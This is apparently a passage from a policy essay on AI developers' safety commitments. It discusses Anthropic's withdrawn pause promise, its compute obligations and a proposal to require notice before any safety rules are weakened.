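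The policy argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A rigid rule can also preserve a mistake. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Brundage, who wants developers to find ways to prove their good intentions, accepts that decisive proof might require giving up more flexibility than some parties can tolerate.

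These arguments justify correcting bad tests and making some promises conditional on what competitors do, but not changing a promise without notice. A competitor gains little assurance from a commitment that the developer can withdraw once it becomes expensive, and the expense could be enormous. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made $895.4 billion of compute commitments. Mowshowitz reads the company as claiming in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Those obligations and that business plan would put any future board under pressure to train more, whatever the current board intends.

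A developer could keep some flexibility by tightening safety rules immediately but giving 90 days' notice before weakening them. An outside body could shorten the wait if the old rule had itself become dangerous. Under that arrangement, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but the promise would have stayed in force until 25 May 2026. The outside body would also have to decide which changes count as weakening. Anthropic described its April change to the AI research threshold as a clarification, although a developer that doubled its researchers' productivity without doubling its overall progress would now clearly fall below the threshold.
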